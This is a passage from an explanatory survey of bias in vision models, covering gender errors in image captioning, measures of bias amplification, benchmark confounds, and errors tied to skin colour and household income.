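where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. When the caption has "man", the two probabilities change places. L_Con adds up these penalties in the same way as L_AC.

Because the penalty is a ratio, the model can shift probability to neutral words without increasing it. If the model gives "woman" 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3 for an image of a woman, the penalty is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If it gives "woman" 0.05, "man" 0.02 and "person" 0.93, the penalty is still 0.4. The ordinary loss would rise from 0.69 to 3.0, because it depends only on the probability of the exact word in the caption, "woman".

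The full loss is

L = L_CE + 10 L_AC + L_Con

where L_CE is the ordinary caption loss. The weights are the ones that worked best on a validation set, which is a set of images kept aside for such choices. Either new term alone leaves a way out. A model can lower the Confident Loss by using the setting, and it can lower the Appearance Confusion Loss by becoming vague about everybody. To keep both low, it has to get its information about gender from the pixels inside the outline.

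Someone still has to decide which pixels are legitimate evidence of gender. The person's outline includes their clothes, so the Equalizer can learn that a dress indicates a woman. Burns and colleagues note that this may be inappropriate for some uses.

### What changed for women and for men

The Equalizer lowered the overall error rate from 12.83% to 7.02%. It described 13.0% of women as men, down from 34.1%. A little over half of this drop came from describing more women correctly, and the rest came from using gender-neutral captions.

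The share of men whose captions gave the correct gender fell from 75.1% to 59.0%. Nearly all of the captions that changed became neutral, and the share of men described as women rose only from 4.2% to 4.6%. The results for women and men therefore became more similar partly because the model did worse on men, which fairness researchers call levelling down. Whether replacing "man" with "person" makes a caption worse depends on how the caption is used. A blind user who wants to know who is in a photograph may want the gender, but a neutral word is usually better than the wrong gender.

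Most of the benefit came from the Confident Loss. On its own, it reduced wrong captions for women to 16.0% and kept 67.6% of captions for men correct. It also doesn't need outlines of people. Adding the second loss removed another 3 points of error for women but lowered correct captions for men by 8.6 points, so a developer might reasonably prefer the Confident Loss alone.

Some of the Equalizer's added caution matches how people describe the images. Burns and colleagues grouped the images by how many of the five annotators had named a gender, a rough guide to how visible gender was. When they expected a gendered word if at least one annotator had used one, the Equalizer did badly because it used many neutral words. When they required at least three annotators, it was more accurate than the other models. For images where at least four annotators had named a gender, Hendricks and colleagues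 reported that the Equalizer gave the correct gender for 74.6% of women and 75.9% of men, compared with 62.8% and 86.2% for standard training. Accuracy for men still fell by about ten points on these images, so the caution wasn't limited to unclear pictures.

### Did the gender word depend on the person?

A lower error rate doesn't show which parts of the image the model used, so Burns and colleagues also made explanation maps, which mark the regions that most influenced a word. One method, Grad-CAM, calculates the map from signals inside the image network. The other covers one square of the image at a time and records how much less likely "man" or "woman" becomes. In a test called the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its strongest point falls inside the person's outline.

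With the covering method, the standard model scored 40.4% for men and the Equalizer 51.1%, while a randomly chosen point scored 17.5%. With Grad-CAM, Hendricks and colleagues reported a rise from 40.7% to 48.7% for women and men together. The Equalizer's strongest point therefore fell on the person more often than the standard model's, but it was still outside the person about half the time. Both kinds of map are coarse, with 64 or about 100 squares for the whole image, so some misses may have been close to the person.

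When the map's strongest point was on an object, that object was more often an umbrella, bench or suitcase for the word "woman", and more often a truck, couch or pizza for "man". This fits the idea that the model used these objects as cues, though a map alone can't prove it.

A more direct test is to hide the people in the test images. Without any evidence about the person, a model should name women and men about equally often. The Equalizer named 1.98 men for each woman. With the Confident Loss alone the figure was 3.45, and it was higher still for the models without either new loss. The test doesn't show how much of this excess of men came from the scene and how much from a general lean towards "man". The people were hidden by filling in their outlines, so their silhouettes may also have given some information away.

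Bhargava tried the opposite, training a separate classifier on crops that showed little but the person. It recognised 83.3% of women, while a captioning model given the full picture recognised 66.3%. For men, the figures were almost the same, 85.6% and 85.5%. The photographs evidently contained enough information to recognise most of the women, but the captioning model had not used it. The models differed in more than the crop, because Bhargava also trained the classifier specifically to recognise gender and gave images of women three times the weight of images of men.

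The models' captions also exaggerated some pairings of gender and objects, an effect known as bias amplification. Of the human captions that mentioned a motorcycle and a person, 40% used a word for a man. The share was 81% in the standard model's captions and 65% in the Equalizer's. For women and umbrellas, the shares were 40%, 64% and 56%, in the same order.

### Snowboarders in the title and in the data

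The title suggests that the model mistook women on snowboards for men. In the introduction, Burns and colleagues mention a system that always writes "man" for snowboarding scenes, but only as an example of a mistake to avoid. The supplement reports the percentage of images for which the model named the wrong gender, for snowboards and nine other objects. The first five objects in the table appear disproportionately with women in the training data, and the last five with men.

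| Object in the image | Standard training | Confident Loss only | Equalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 30.3 | 21.0 | 17.6 |
| Kitchen | 27.7 | 15.7 | 18.1 |
| Cell phone | 17.2 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Table | 20.0 | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| Food | 15.4 | 8.5 | 12.8 |
| Skateboard | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Baseball | 7.2 | 8.5 | 11.3 |
| Tie | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Motorcycle | 8.3 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Snowboard | 7.3 | 3.1 | 8.1 |

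On snowboard images, the error rate rose from 7.3% to 8.1% with the Equalizer. The difference between the ratio of women to men in its captions and the ratio in the human captions nevertheless shrank from 0.094 to 0.033. Both can happen because the ratio doesn't depend on which picture each caption belongs to. If 90 images show a man on a snowboard and 10 show a woman, a model that describes all the women as men and ten of the men as women matches the true ratio but gets 20 images wrong. The increase of 0.8 points may amount to only a few pictures, so it is weak evidence of harm, but it is not the improvement the title suggests.

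If nearly everyone pictured with a skateboard is a man, a model can always write "man" and seldom be wrong. It then misidentifies the few women, much as classifiers trained on the Waterbirds dataset often misclassify waterbirds on land. The low error rates for skateboards and ties are therefore not evidence that the model recognised people well.

The standard model named too few women in its captions for kitchen images. The human captions had 0.946 women for each man, but the model's had only 0.586. A model that simply linked kitchens with women would have named too many, so the general lean towards "man" seems to have outweighed the cue from the setting. With the Equalizer, the ratio was 1.0.

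### COCO-GB: tests with balanced and reversed settings

The 500 women and 500 men in the study's second test set were still in their usual settings. Tang and colleagues created two new ways of dividing COCO, called COCO-GB V1 and V2, to separate gender from setting. For each of COCO's 80 kinds of object, they calculated

bias = count(object, men) / (count(object, men) + count(object, women))

where 0.5 means that the object appears equally often with women and men. The average in the training data was 0.65, and 90% of the objects appeared more often with men.

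For V1, Tang and colleagues picked 500 images of each gender from an existing test set so that each object appeared about equally often with both, which brought the average bias down to 0.52. Models already trained on the matching training set could be tested on V1 without retraining. For V2, Tang and colleagues moved images between the training and test sets, starting with the objects most skewed toward one gender, so that the test images show combinations that are unusual in the training images, such as women with skateboards. Models need retraining before they can be tested on V2.

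On V1, eleven captioning models described an average of about 17% of women as men and 8% of men as women, but the rates varied widely. AdapAtt, which chooses which image regions to use for each word, gave the wrong gender for 26.8% of women and 3.8% of men. Neural Baby Talk, which also uses a separate object detector, did so for 9.3% of women and 4.3% of men. One model made more mistakes about men than about women.

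The average error rate was 12.1%, compared with 7.7% on the original test set. Part of this increase probably comes from the larger share of women, as in the snowboarder study, rather than from reliance on the setting.

Ordinary measures of caption quality did not reveal the problem. AdapAtt scored well on them, since one wrong gender word hardly changes how closely a caption matches the human ones. When Tang and colleagues trained four models directly to raise one of these scores, three became worse at describing women. The error rate of one of the three, TopDown, rose from 9.0% to 15.1%.

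The next table shows the percentage of images for which a model called Att named the wrong gender after being trained in different ways. GAIC, the study's own remedy, finds the regions that Att used for the gender word, removes them from the image and trains the model to write a neutral caption for what is left. The last row adds outlines of people for a tenth of the training images.

| Training | V1: women | V1: men | V2: women | V2: men |
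|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1 | 4.4 | 28.3 | 4.9 |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 24.3 | 7.4 | 25.5 | 11.5 |
| Gender words count ten times | 26.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 11.7 |
| GAIC | 16.9 | 4.2 | 18.0 | 10.7 |
| GAIC with some outlines | 13.1 | 4.0 | 15.2 | 8.1 |

With standard training, reversing the settings raised the error for women by only about three points and hardly changed it for men. A model that relied on the setting alone would have done far worse and described many of the men as women. Att evidently used the image of the person as well as the setting, but still tended to predict "man" in unfamiliar settings. The comparison is approximate because the two versions contain different images.

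With GAIC, correct captions for men on V1 rose from 62.7% to 77.3%, so improving captions for women need not make captions for men worse. The Equalizer had lowered the rate of correct captions for men in the earlier study. GAIC also lowered it on V2, from 77.9% to 68.9%, and wrong captions for men more than doubled.

### The rest of the caption, and newer models

A captioning model can get a person's gender right and still describe them in stereotyped terms. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, removed the gender words from captions and trained a program to guess the gender from what remained. Their score measures how much easier it is to guess from a model's captions than from human ones. The Equalizer reduced gender errors from 12.9% to 7.7% in their tests, but its score rose from 7.2 to 11.8, the highest of the nine models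 they compared.

Hirota and colleagues think that the pressure to get the gender right may lead the model to add other words associated with that gender, even when the image doesn't support them. This is plausible because each word in a generated caption depends on the earlier ones. Bhargava found that 433 of the 2,658 training phrases beginning "a man in a" continue with "suit", and that a captioning model wrote "a man in a suit and tie" for pictures without a suit. The Equalizer's losses apply to the gender word and don't prevent the model from adding these other words.

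The original error has become much rarer on COCO. In the tests by Hirota and colleagues, OSCAR, a newer captioning model, named the wrong gender only 1.4% of the time, though its score for the remaining words was 9.2. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested six more recent vision-language models on 2,130 COCO images of single people. The error rates for women and men differed by less than 2 points in every model, with neutral captions counted as correct. But when the same models had to choose between "his" and "her" for people at work, the difference reached 45 points in one model.

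Guessing gender has proved harder to remove. For *BioPro*, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025) used COCO images whose annotators had marked the person's gender as "unsure". LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, used gendered words in 36.2% of its captions for these images, and its successor LLaVA-NeXT in 15.9%. Instructing LLaVA-1.5 not to assign a gender to unclear figures lowered its rate to 21.8% or 16.3%, depending on the wording. But the same instructions also lowered the rate for people whose gender was clear, from 80.3% to 61.8% or 54.9%.

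## Measuring how errors fall on different groups of people

A correlation between gender and other attributes of an image can cause errors in two directions. The scene can change the gender a model predicts, as when a captioning model describes a woman on a motorcycle as a man. The person's gender can also change the model's predictions about other attributes, such as an activity, an object or, in CelebA, hair colour.

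The two faults need different remedies. A developer can remove the first by having the model write "person" every time. The model could still use gender to decide whether somebody is cooking or repairing a car, so the second fault would remain.

Correcting a model's errors about gender can even worsen its errors about the rest of the scene, as with the Equalizer's more stereotyped captions. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) shows a picture that an ordinary model captioned as a man riding a motorcycle with a dog on the back, and that the Equalizer captioned as a woman sitting on a bench next to a dog. The Equalizer got the gender right but the scene wrong. The paper shows only a few such captions and doesn't say how common they are.

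### Why the most accurate answer can fail women

In an example with invented numbers, a collection of photographs has three men for every woman, and snowboards are three times as common in pictures of men as in pictures of women, so there are nine men for every woman among the snowboarders. A person's appearance suggests the right gender five times out of six, for women and men alike, so an appearance that suggests a woman is five times as common among women as among men.

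A model can combine these pieces of evidence by multiplying the odds. For a female snowboarder whose appearance suggests a woman, the odds of "man" are 3 × 3 × 1/5, or 9 to 5, a probability of 64%. For a male snowboarder whose appearance is equally clear, the odds are 3 × 3 × 5, or 45 to 1. The model therefore labels both people "man", misclassifying the woman even though she is as easy to recognise as the man.

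The table shows what this means for 60 snowboarders, of whom 54 are men and 6 are women.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance suggests a woman | 5 | 9 |
| Appearance suggests a man | 1 | 45 |

Men are the majority in both rows, so a model that always picks the more likely label labels everyone a man. It is right 54 times out of 60, or 90%. No rule using the same information can do better on test data with these proportions, because changing the answer in either row loses more correct labels than it gains. A model that used appearance alone would be right only 50 times, or 83%.

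The more accurate model makes six errors, all on women. The model that uses appearance makes ten errors, nine on men and one on a woman, so it misclassifies one in six people of each gender. If half the snowboarders were women, its accuracy would still be 83%, while the other model's would drop to 50%.

The example also shows how a 90% share of men becomes 100%. The probability of "man" averages exactly 90% over the 60 pictures, so the exaggeration comes from replacing each probability with the more likely label. Choosing labels at random in proportion to the probabilities would keep the expected share of men at 90%, but accuracy would fall to about 86%.

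*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) derives a formula for this effect in a simple case where the features of each class follow a bell curve. By this formula, if one label applies to three quarters of the cases and the two class averages are half a standard deviation apart, the most accurate classifier gives the more common label almost 99% of the time, and any correction lowers its accuracy.

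They also found a kind of exaggeration that developers can remove without this drawback. When training data is scarce, the usual training method gives too much weight to features that are only weakly related to the label. If most of these features point to one label, the model predicts it too often. Removing such features eliminated 95% of the excess in a network trained on CelebA to predict the label "attractive".

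Current vision-language models also over-predict one gender when they have to choose, but not always the one that is more common in the occupation. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested four models on generated pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. When asked to describe the person's activity, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. When asked to guess male or female, all four answered "male" for every picture of a chef, although 26% of American chefs are women. But they also answered "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdressers, although 92% of hairdressers are women. A model that picked the likelier gender for each occupation would have answered "female" for the hairdressers, so these models must also lean towards "male" in general.

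### Error rates and differences in outcomes

The most direct measure is the error rate per group, which is the number of wrong answers about a group divided by the number of images of that group. A difference in outcomes compares how often the model gives a certain answer for each group, whether or not the answer is right. The next table applies both measures to the invented snowboarders, along with bias amplification, which the next part defines.

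| Measure | Picks the likelier gender | Goes by appearance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 83% |
| Error rate for women | 100% | 17% |
| Error rate for men | 0% | 17% |
| Share of men called "man" minus share of women called "man" | 0 points | 67 points |
| Bias amplification | +10 points | −13 points |

Here the error rates correctly identify the model that performs poorly for women. The difference in outcomes is zero for that model, because it gives everyone the same answer, and large for the model that performs equally well for both genders. The difference in outcomes is the wrong measure when the correct answer depends on the group.

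A difference in outcomes is more useful when the answer should not depend on the group, or when no correct answer exists. Nobody can tell from a photograph whether a stranger is selfish, so a model has no error rate on that question, but if the model answers "yes" more often for men than for women, the difference is still informative.

Error rates depend on what counts as an error. Xiang and colleagues count gender-neutral captions as correct, so a model that always wrote "person" would have an error rate of zero for both genders. They therefore also report how often each model mentions gender.

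Small test sets also make measured gaps between groups less reliable. Xiang and colleagues report that the gap between women and men reversed direction from one captioning dataset to another in three of six models. The smaller dataset had only 119 test images of each gender, so one error changes a group's rate by 0.84 points. The gap on that dataset was 0.84 points for all three models, so each reversal depended on a single error. The contrast between their captioning results and the much larger gaps in the choice between "his" and "her" is stronger evidence that one test isn't enough.

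An accuracy gap also doesn't show which way the model errs. In an example from Wang and Russakovsky, 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men are painting. Suppose a model is always right about the men. If it says that all 40 women are painting, it makes ten errors and strengthens the link between women and painting. If it recognises only 20 of the 30 women who are painting and makes no other mistakes, it also makes ten errors but weakens the link. The accuracy gap is 25 points in both cases.

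Researchers often report either the true positive rate, which here is the share of painters whom the model recognises, or the false positive rate, which is the share of other people whom it wrongly calls painters. In this example, the false positive rate differs between women and men only when the model overpredicts painting, and the true positive rate differs only when the model underpredicts it. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) criticises studies that use such differences to judge whether a model depends less on a learned link. In this example, reporting both rates for each group avoids missing a difference that appears in only one of them.

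### Bias amplification

Bias amplification compares a model's outputs with its training data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) defined it using a bias score, the share of one gender among the images with a given activity or object. Tang and colleagues later used the same kind of score for COCO-GB. In the 2017 paper's training set, a collection of activity pictures called imSitu, women were doing the cooking in 67% of the cooking images. In the model's predictions for new images, the share was 84%, an amplification of 17 percentage points.

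To get one number for a whole model, Zhao and colleagues took the gender with a training score above 0.5 for each activity or object, calculated how much that gender's score rose from the training data to the model's predictions, and averaged the results. The average rise was 0.050 for 212 activities in imSitu and 0.036 for 66 objects in COCO. For the more skewed activities and objects, those with a training score above 0.7, it was higher, at 0.072 in imSitu and 0.081 in COCO.

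Measuring amplification requires no correct labels for the test images, only the assumption that they resemble the training images. But it treats the training data as the standard. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that a model can give a label at very different rates to women and men and still show no amplification, as long as the training data had the same difference. For example, if every snowboarder in the training data is a man, a model that labels every snowboarder as a man shows no amplification.

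Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, demonstrated bias amplification with two artificial groups of images. They created the groups by inverting some of the images, which let them control how strongly group and label were linked. On pictures of clothing, amplification was zero when the link was absent or perfect, and consistently positive in between. It occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the label, which fits the finding by Hermann and colleagues that networks favour features that are easy to extract.

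Wang and Russakovsky found further faults in the 2017 measure, including that it ignores how common each gender is overall. Men appear in 56% of COCO's oven images, so the measure treats ovens as linked to men. But men make up about 71% of the people in the dataset, so ovens are linked to women. The model lowered the share of men with ovens by 10 points, which strengthened the link to women, but the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

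A general tendency to predict one gender can also look like amplification. The COCO model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true share was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky raised the probability required for "man" until the shares matched, the average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001 on the test set. Zhao and colleagues had proposed a more elaborate remedy, which adjusts the labels of all test images together to keep each object's gender ratio close to the training ratio, but it lowered the average only to 0.021. Much of the measured amplification therefore seems to have come from the general tendency to predict "man", not from particular objects. Neither correction guarantees that the model labels the right individuals as women.

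### Separating the two directions

The 2017 measure also doesn't separate errors in predicting objects from errors in predicting gender. Men appeared in 70% of COCO's keyboard images and in 83% of the images where the model predicted a keyboard. The model could have predicted keyboards too often beside men, or men too often beside keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky used the correct labels to tell which. In images that showed men, the model predicted a keyboard 0.20% of the time, below the correct rate of 0.32%. In images that showed keyboards, it called 78% of the people men instead of 70%, so the fault was in the gender prediction.

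Their directional measure applies this check to every pair of a group A, such as women, and a label T, such as painting:

- Person to scene: Δ = P(model predicts T | A) − P(T | A)
- Scene to person: Δ = P(model predicts A | T) − P(A | T)

If A and T occur together more often than their overall frequencies would suggest, Δ keeps its sign. Otherwise its sign is reversed, so a positive number always means a stronger link. The score for each direction is the average of these values over all pairs. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) extends the idea to captions.

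Wang and Russakovsky tested the measure by hiding the people in COCO images. The score from scene to person rose from 0.027 to 0.049, as expected when a model has to guess gender from the surroundings. The score from person to scene fell from 0.001 to −0.005. The 2017 measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, but it didn't show that only one direction had become worse.

These scores vary between training runs. When Wang and Russakovsky trained three network designs on CelebA five times each, a standard accuracy measure ranked the designs consistently, but the uncertainty ranges for bias amplification overlapped too much to rank them. They recommend reporting confidence intervals, which 25 of the 48 fairness papers they surveyed left out.

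Even when the directions are measured separately, an amplification score of zero doesn't mean that a model is fair. Wang and Russakovsky examined a tool that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. The tool showed almost no amplification, but its false positive rates differed widely between two racial groups. The measure suits tasks where the labels are reliable and the goal is to match the data.

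A negative score isn't necessarily good either. *OxonFair* (2024) notes that a model can lower its score by giving a label too rarely to the group in which it is most common, or too often to a group in which it is less common. The paper therefore uses the absolute value of each difference.

### Cancelled scores and hidden cues

Averages can also hide amplification. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) describe a model with amplification scores of +0.61 and −0.60 for two attributes, but an overall score of about zero. They too use absolute differences, so that increases and decreases don't cancel out.

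Zhao, Andrews and Xiang also measure combinations of attributes. In imSitu, "unloading" and "indoors" are each more common with men, but the two together are more common with women, who often appear unloading laundry or dishes. In an artificial dataset, they balanced each attribute individually between two groups but left combinations unbalanced. The older measures gave zero, although the model had strengthened several links between combinations and groups.

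Because their solution uses absolute values, it no longer shows whether a link became stronger or weaker. Rare combinations also make the result noisy. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) proposes leaving out combinations with too few training images.

The 2017 measure and the directional one can also miss a model's reliance on an unlabelled cue when the data is balanced. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, give the example of a dataset with equal numbers of women and men cooking, in which mostly the women wear hairnets. A model can use the hairnets to predict gender, but both measures are still zero. With two genders, every increase for one is an equal decrease for the other, and in balanced data the directional measure applies the same sign to both changes, so they cancel out.

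Tokas and colleagues instead measure how well a small program can predict one label from another, such as gender from the objects in an image. If D is its success with the correct labels and M its success when it predicts the model's gender labels from the same objects, the score is

DPA = (M − D) / (M + D)

where random errors added to the correct labels first make them as inaccurate as the model's. A similar measure in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), called leakage, doesn't separate the two directions.

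Tokas and colleagues tested this on 6,156 COCO images in which each of 12 objects appeared equally often with women and men. As they hid more of the person, the estimated contribution of the surroundings to the gender prediction rose from 46% to 49%, and DPA rose from 0.02 to 0.10, while the directional measure stayed at zero. But DPA combines all pairs into one number, so it can't show which object caused the problem. They still prefer the directional measure where equal counts are unrealistic, as in hiring, where most applicants of either gender are rejected.

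### How objects and backgrounds distort bias scores

A measure can also be misleading when women and men appear in different surroundings in the test images. If a model answers a question differently for the two groups, it may be reacting to the people or to the objects around them. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, tested how much this matters in four widely used collections of real photographs: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE.

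They first trained classifiers to predict gender from one kind of information at a time, using equal numbers of women and men, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For colour, they shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels. For lighting, they kept only coarse information about brightness. For objects, they used a list of what a detector had found, and for the background, they blacked out the person.

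| Benchmark | Colour (%) | Lighting (%) | Objects (%) | Background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 56.3 | 51.0 | 76.3 | 60.9 |
| FACET | 57.0 | 49.9 | 70.6 | 62.1 |
| MIAP | 57.5 | 51.7 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
| PHASE | 68.0 | 60.1 | 81.3 | 66.3 |

The list of objects alone predicted gender with 71% to 81% accuracy. Some of the objects may be things people wear, such as ties, so the surroundings may not account for all of this accuracy.

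Hirota and colleagues then altered the test images and measured the models' bias again. They shifted the colours, changed the brightness, blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the detected objects, or blurred everything except the person. To check that gender remained visible, they asked people to identify it in 200 images with the strongest alterations. The answers matched the original labels at least 99.5% of the time.

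They tested two kinds of vision-language model. Six models answered questions such as "Is this person selfish?" with yes, no or unsure, and the bias score was the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. Five versions of CLIP and similar models ranked photographs by how well they matched descriptions such as "A photo of a doctor". For these, the score measured how far the top 1,000 results departed from equal numbers of women and men. If M is the score on the original images and M′ the score on the altered ones, the sensitivity is

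Δ = 100 × |M − M′| / |M|

Even the weakest background blur changed scores by up to 175% in the models that answered questions and 43% in the CLIP group. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed them by up to 49% and 22%, respectively. Changing the brightness shifted scores by less than 10% in the first group and usually by less than 3% in the second. This small effect fits the idea that the shifts come from features linked to gender, since lighting was the weakest clue to gender in all four benchmarks.

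The 175% increase comes from mPLUG-Owl3 on COCO-gender, where the gap between women and men grew from 0.92 to 2.53 percentage points. A small original gap makes any change look large as a percentage, so Hirota and colleagues left out cases where it was below half a point. Still, a shift of a point or less can change which model looks best. On FACET, Qwen2-VL had the smallest gap of the five models they ranked, at 0.65 points. With 30% of the objects hidden, its gap was 1.10 points, the second largest.

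Hirota and colleagues conclude that current scores often reflect the surroundings rather than gender bias, but their results for the CLIP group are mixed. Blacking out 10% of the objects lowered the score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, so the objects had probably added to the measured bias. But the weakest background blur raised the score in all 20. Perhaps the models relied more on the person when the background was less distinct. If so, some of the original scores understated how strongly the models respond to gender.

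Hirota and colleagues don't expect a benchmark free of spurious correlations, because nobody can label and balance every feature of a photograph. They recommend reporting each bias score together with its average sensitivity to changes in colour, lighting, objects and background. In their example, a model with a gap of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a gap of 0.03 and a sensitivity of 50%.

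They also suggest a combined score, bias × (1 + αΔ), where α determines how much sensitivity counts. With Δ written as a fraction and α = 1, their two example models score 0.055 and 0.045, so the less stable model still gets the better score. The order reverses only when α is greater than 2. Reporting bias and Δ separately avoids an arbitrary choice of α.

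## Evidence on race, region, patients and current vision-language models

A classifier can do badly on a group of people because it relies on a cue that misleads it when that group appears, or because it had too few training images of the group, or of the things they own, to learn to recognise them. Both problems can produce the same error rates, but they need different remedies. Adding images helps with a shortage, but it doesn't stop the classifier relying on a cue unless the new images also break the cue's link with the label. This may be why balancing the numbers of women and men did so little in the snowboarder study.

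To separate these causes, researchers have to change only the suspected cue, either in the test images or in the training data. Most of the evidence on race, region and patients falls short of that standard, sometimes far short.

### Skin colour and the label of an object

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, looked for unwanted cues in a 101-layer network trained on ImageNet. They took images labelled "basketball" and repeatedly made tiny changes to the pixels, each calculated to push the network towards a wrong answer. They called an image a prototype if the network still classified it correctly after ten such steps, and a criticism if one step was enough to change the answer. Unlike criticisms, prototypes fit what the network has learned about basketball. Stock and Cisse then noted who appeared in a selection of both.

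| Images labelled "basketball" | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | about 20% | 90% |

They also collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet that differed mainly in the person's skin colour. The network labelled every photograph of a Black person "basketball" and gave the matching photographs other labels.

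Stock and Cisse suspect that the classifier associates Black people with basketball because they are common in the basketball images and rarer under ImageNet's other labels. A shortage of white players can't explain the association, because white people appear in slightly more of the basketball training images than Black people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Black people appear in 53% of basketball images and 5% of all others, and white people in 55% and 40%. Seeing a Black person then multiplies the odds of "basketball" by 53/5, or about 11, while seeing a white person multiplies them by only 1.4. If that is what happened, the association came from a shortage of images of Black people doing other things.

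Stock and Cisse did not test this hypothesis, and their photo pairs are weaker evidence than they look, because they chose the pairs themselves and the photos in each pair also differ in clothing, pose and background. In an explanation map for one player, the most important regions included the jersey as well as the skin. The network also very often labelled pictures of Asian people in red clothes "ping-pong ball", but this result doesn't separate the effect of a person's appearance from the effect of their clothes.

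*Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* (Kayser-Bril) describes a better-known case from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when hand-held thermometers suddenly became common. In April 2020, AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated systems, tested Google's image-labelling service. The service gave the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer and "electronic device" to a similar picture of a light-skinned person. The testers then tried a picture of a dark-skinned hand with a thermometer, which the service also labelled "gun". When they laid a salmon-coloured patch over the hand in the same picture, the label changed to "monocular".

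Google apologised and changed the service within days. Tracy Frey, a director at the company, called the result "unacceptable" but said the service had mislabelled objects as firearms across a range of skin tones, and that an internal investigation had found no systematic link with skin colour. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher at Delft, tried several more images and also thought the service might simply be inaccurate. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Google now shows the "gun" label only when the software assigns it high confidence. This prevents some wrong labels but does not change which features the network uses.

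The overlay test is better designed than the basketball pairs because the hand, object and background stayed the same. It shows that the colour of the hand region could change that picture's label. But the test used only one picture, the overlay may have hidden detail as well as changing the colour, and the label "monocular" is also wrong. A convincing test would use many hands and objects, with overlays that darken as well as lighten the hand, and would count how often the label "gun" appears in each condition.

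Kayser-Bril thinks that dark-skinned people probably appeared more often in violent scenes in the training images, but gives no data on what they showed. Most image-labelling systems had also been trained on very few pictures of hand-held thermometers. This shortage explains why the service mislabelled the object, but not why its mistake changed with the colour of the hand.

### Household objects in richer and poorer homes

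There is much more evidence on region and income, because a project called Dollar Street photographed the same kinds of household object in homes around the world and recorded each family's income. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used its photographs of 117 kinds of object from 264 homes in 54 countries to test five commercial services and one network trained on public data. Annotators judged whether any of each system's five most confident labels matched the object.

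Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for photographs from homes with monthly incomes below $50 than for those from homes with monthly incomes above $3,500, with incomes adjusted for local prices. All six systems showed the same pattern for income. Accuracy was also about 15 points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States.

DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes, based on looking at the pictures. The objects themselves differ, and they appear in different places, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. All six systems labelled soap from a home in Nepal as food. For soap in a British home, their labels included "sink", "faucet" and "soap dispenser". The British picture shows both a more familiar kind of soap and a bathroom, so it is hard to tell which cause explains the different labels.

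ImageNet, COCO and another large collection also had far too few images from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to population, according to DeVries and colleagues, who mapped the images whose location they could find. Developers had typically found the images in such datasets by searching for English words, which favours places where people tag their photographs in English.

Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, tried to measure which visual differences matter. Annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street images with three typical images of the same object and marked how each one differed, choosing from 16 factors such as background, texture, pose and lighting. For each factor, the researchers then calculated

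error ratio = (P(factor | model is wrong) − P(factor)) / P(factor)

The error ratio is zero if a factor is as common among a model's mistakes as among all the images, and 1 if it is twice as common. A CLIP model's accuracy, again counting five guesses per image, was 25.7% lower on images from low-income homes than on those from high-income homes. Among low-income homes, texture had the highest error ratio, at 1.7, and hidden objects and dark lighting were also important. Annotators had marked an unusual texture in 10.2% of images from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes.

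Background mattered for only some objects. In images from Africa, it was the factor with the highest error ratio for bathrooms (1.1) and showers (1.2), but for sofas the main factor was texture (7.2). These results suggest that some errors come from an unfamiliar setting, but they don't support this as a general explanation for the income gap. They are also only associations, because nobody tested the same object in different settings. The typical images were usually those that an existing network had classified most confidently, so the factors partly measure how far an image is from what networks already handle well.

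In one experiment, Gustafson and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to rely less on texture. On images from low-income households with an unusual texture, accuracy rose from 25.2% to 29.3%, compared with a rise from 32.2% to 33.0% overall. So reliance on texture probably causes some of the errors, though most of them remained.

They considered a shortage of training images an unlikely cause, because the number of ImageNet images of an object hardly predicted a model's accuracy on it. But that check counts images from all households together, and a collection can have thousands of sofa images with hardly any from poor households. Too few images of such homes could explain the income gap about as well as any spurious cue.

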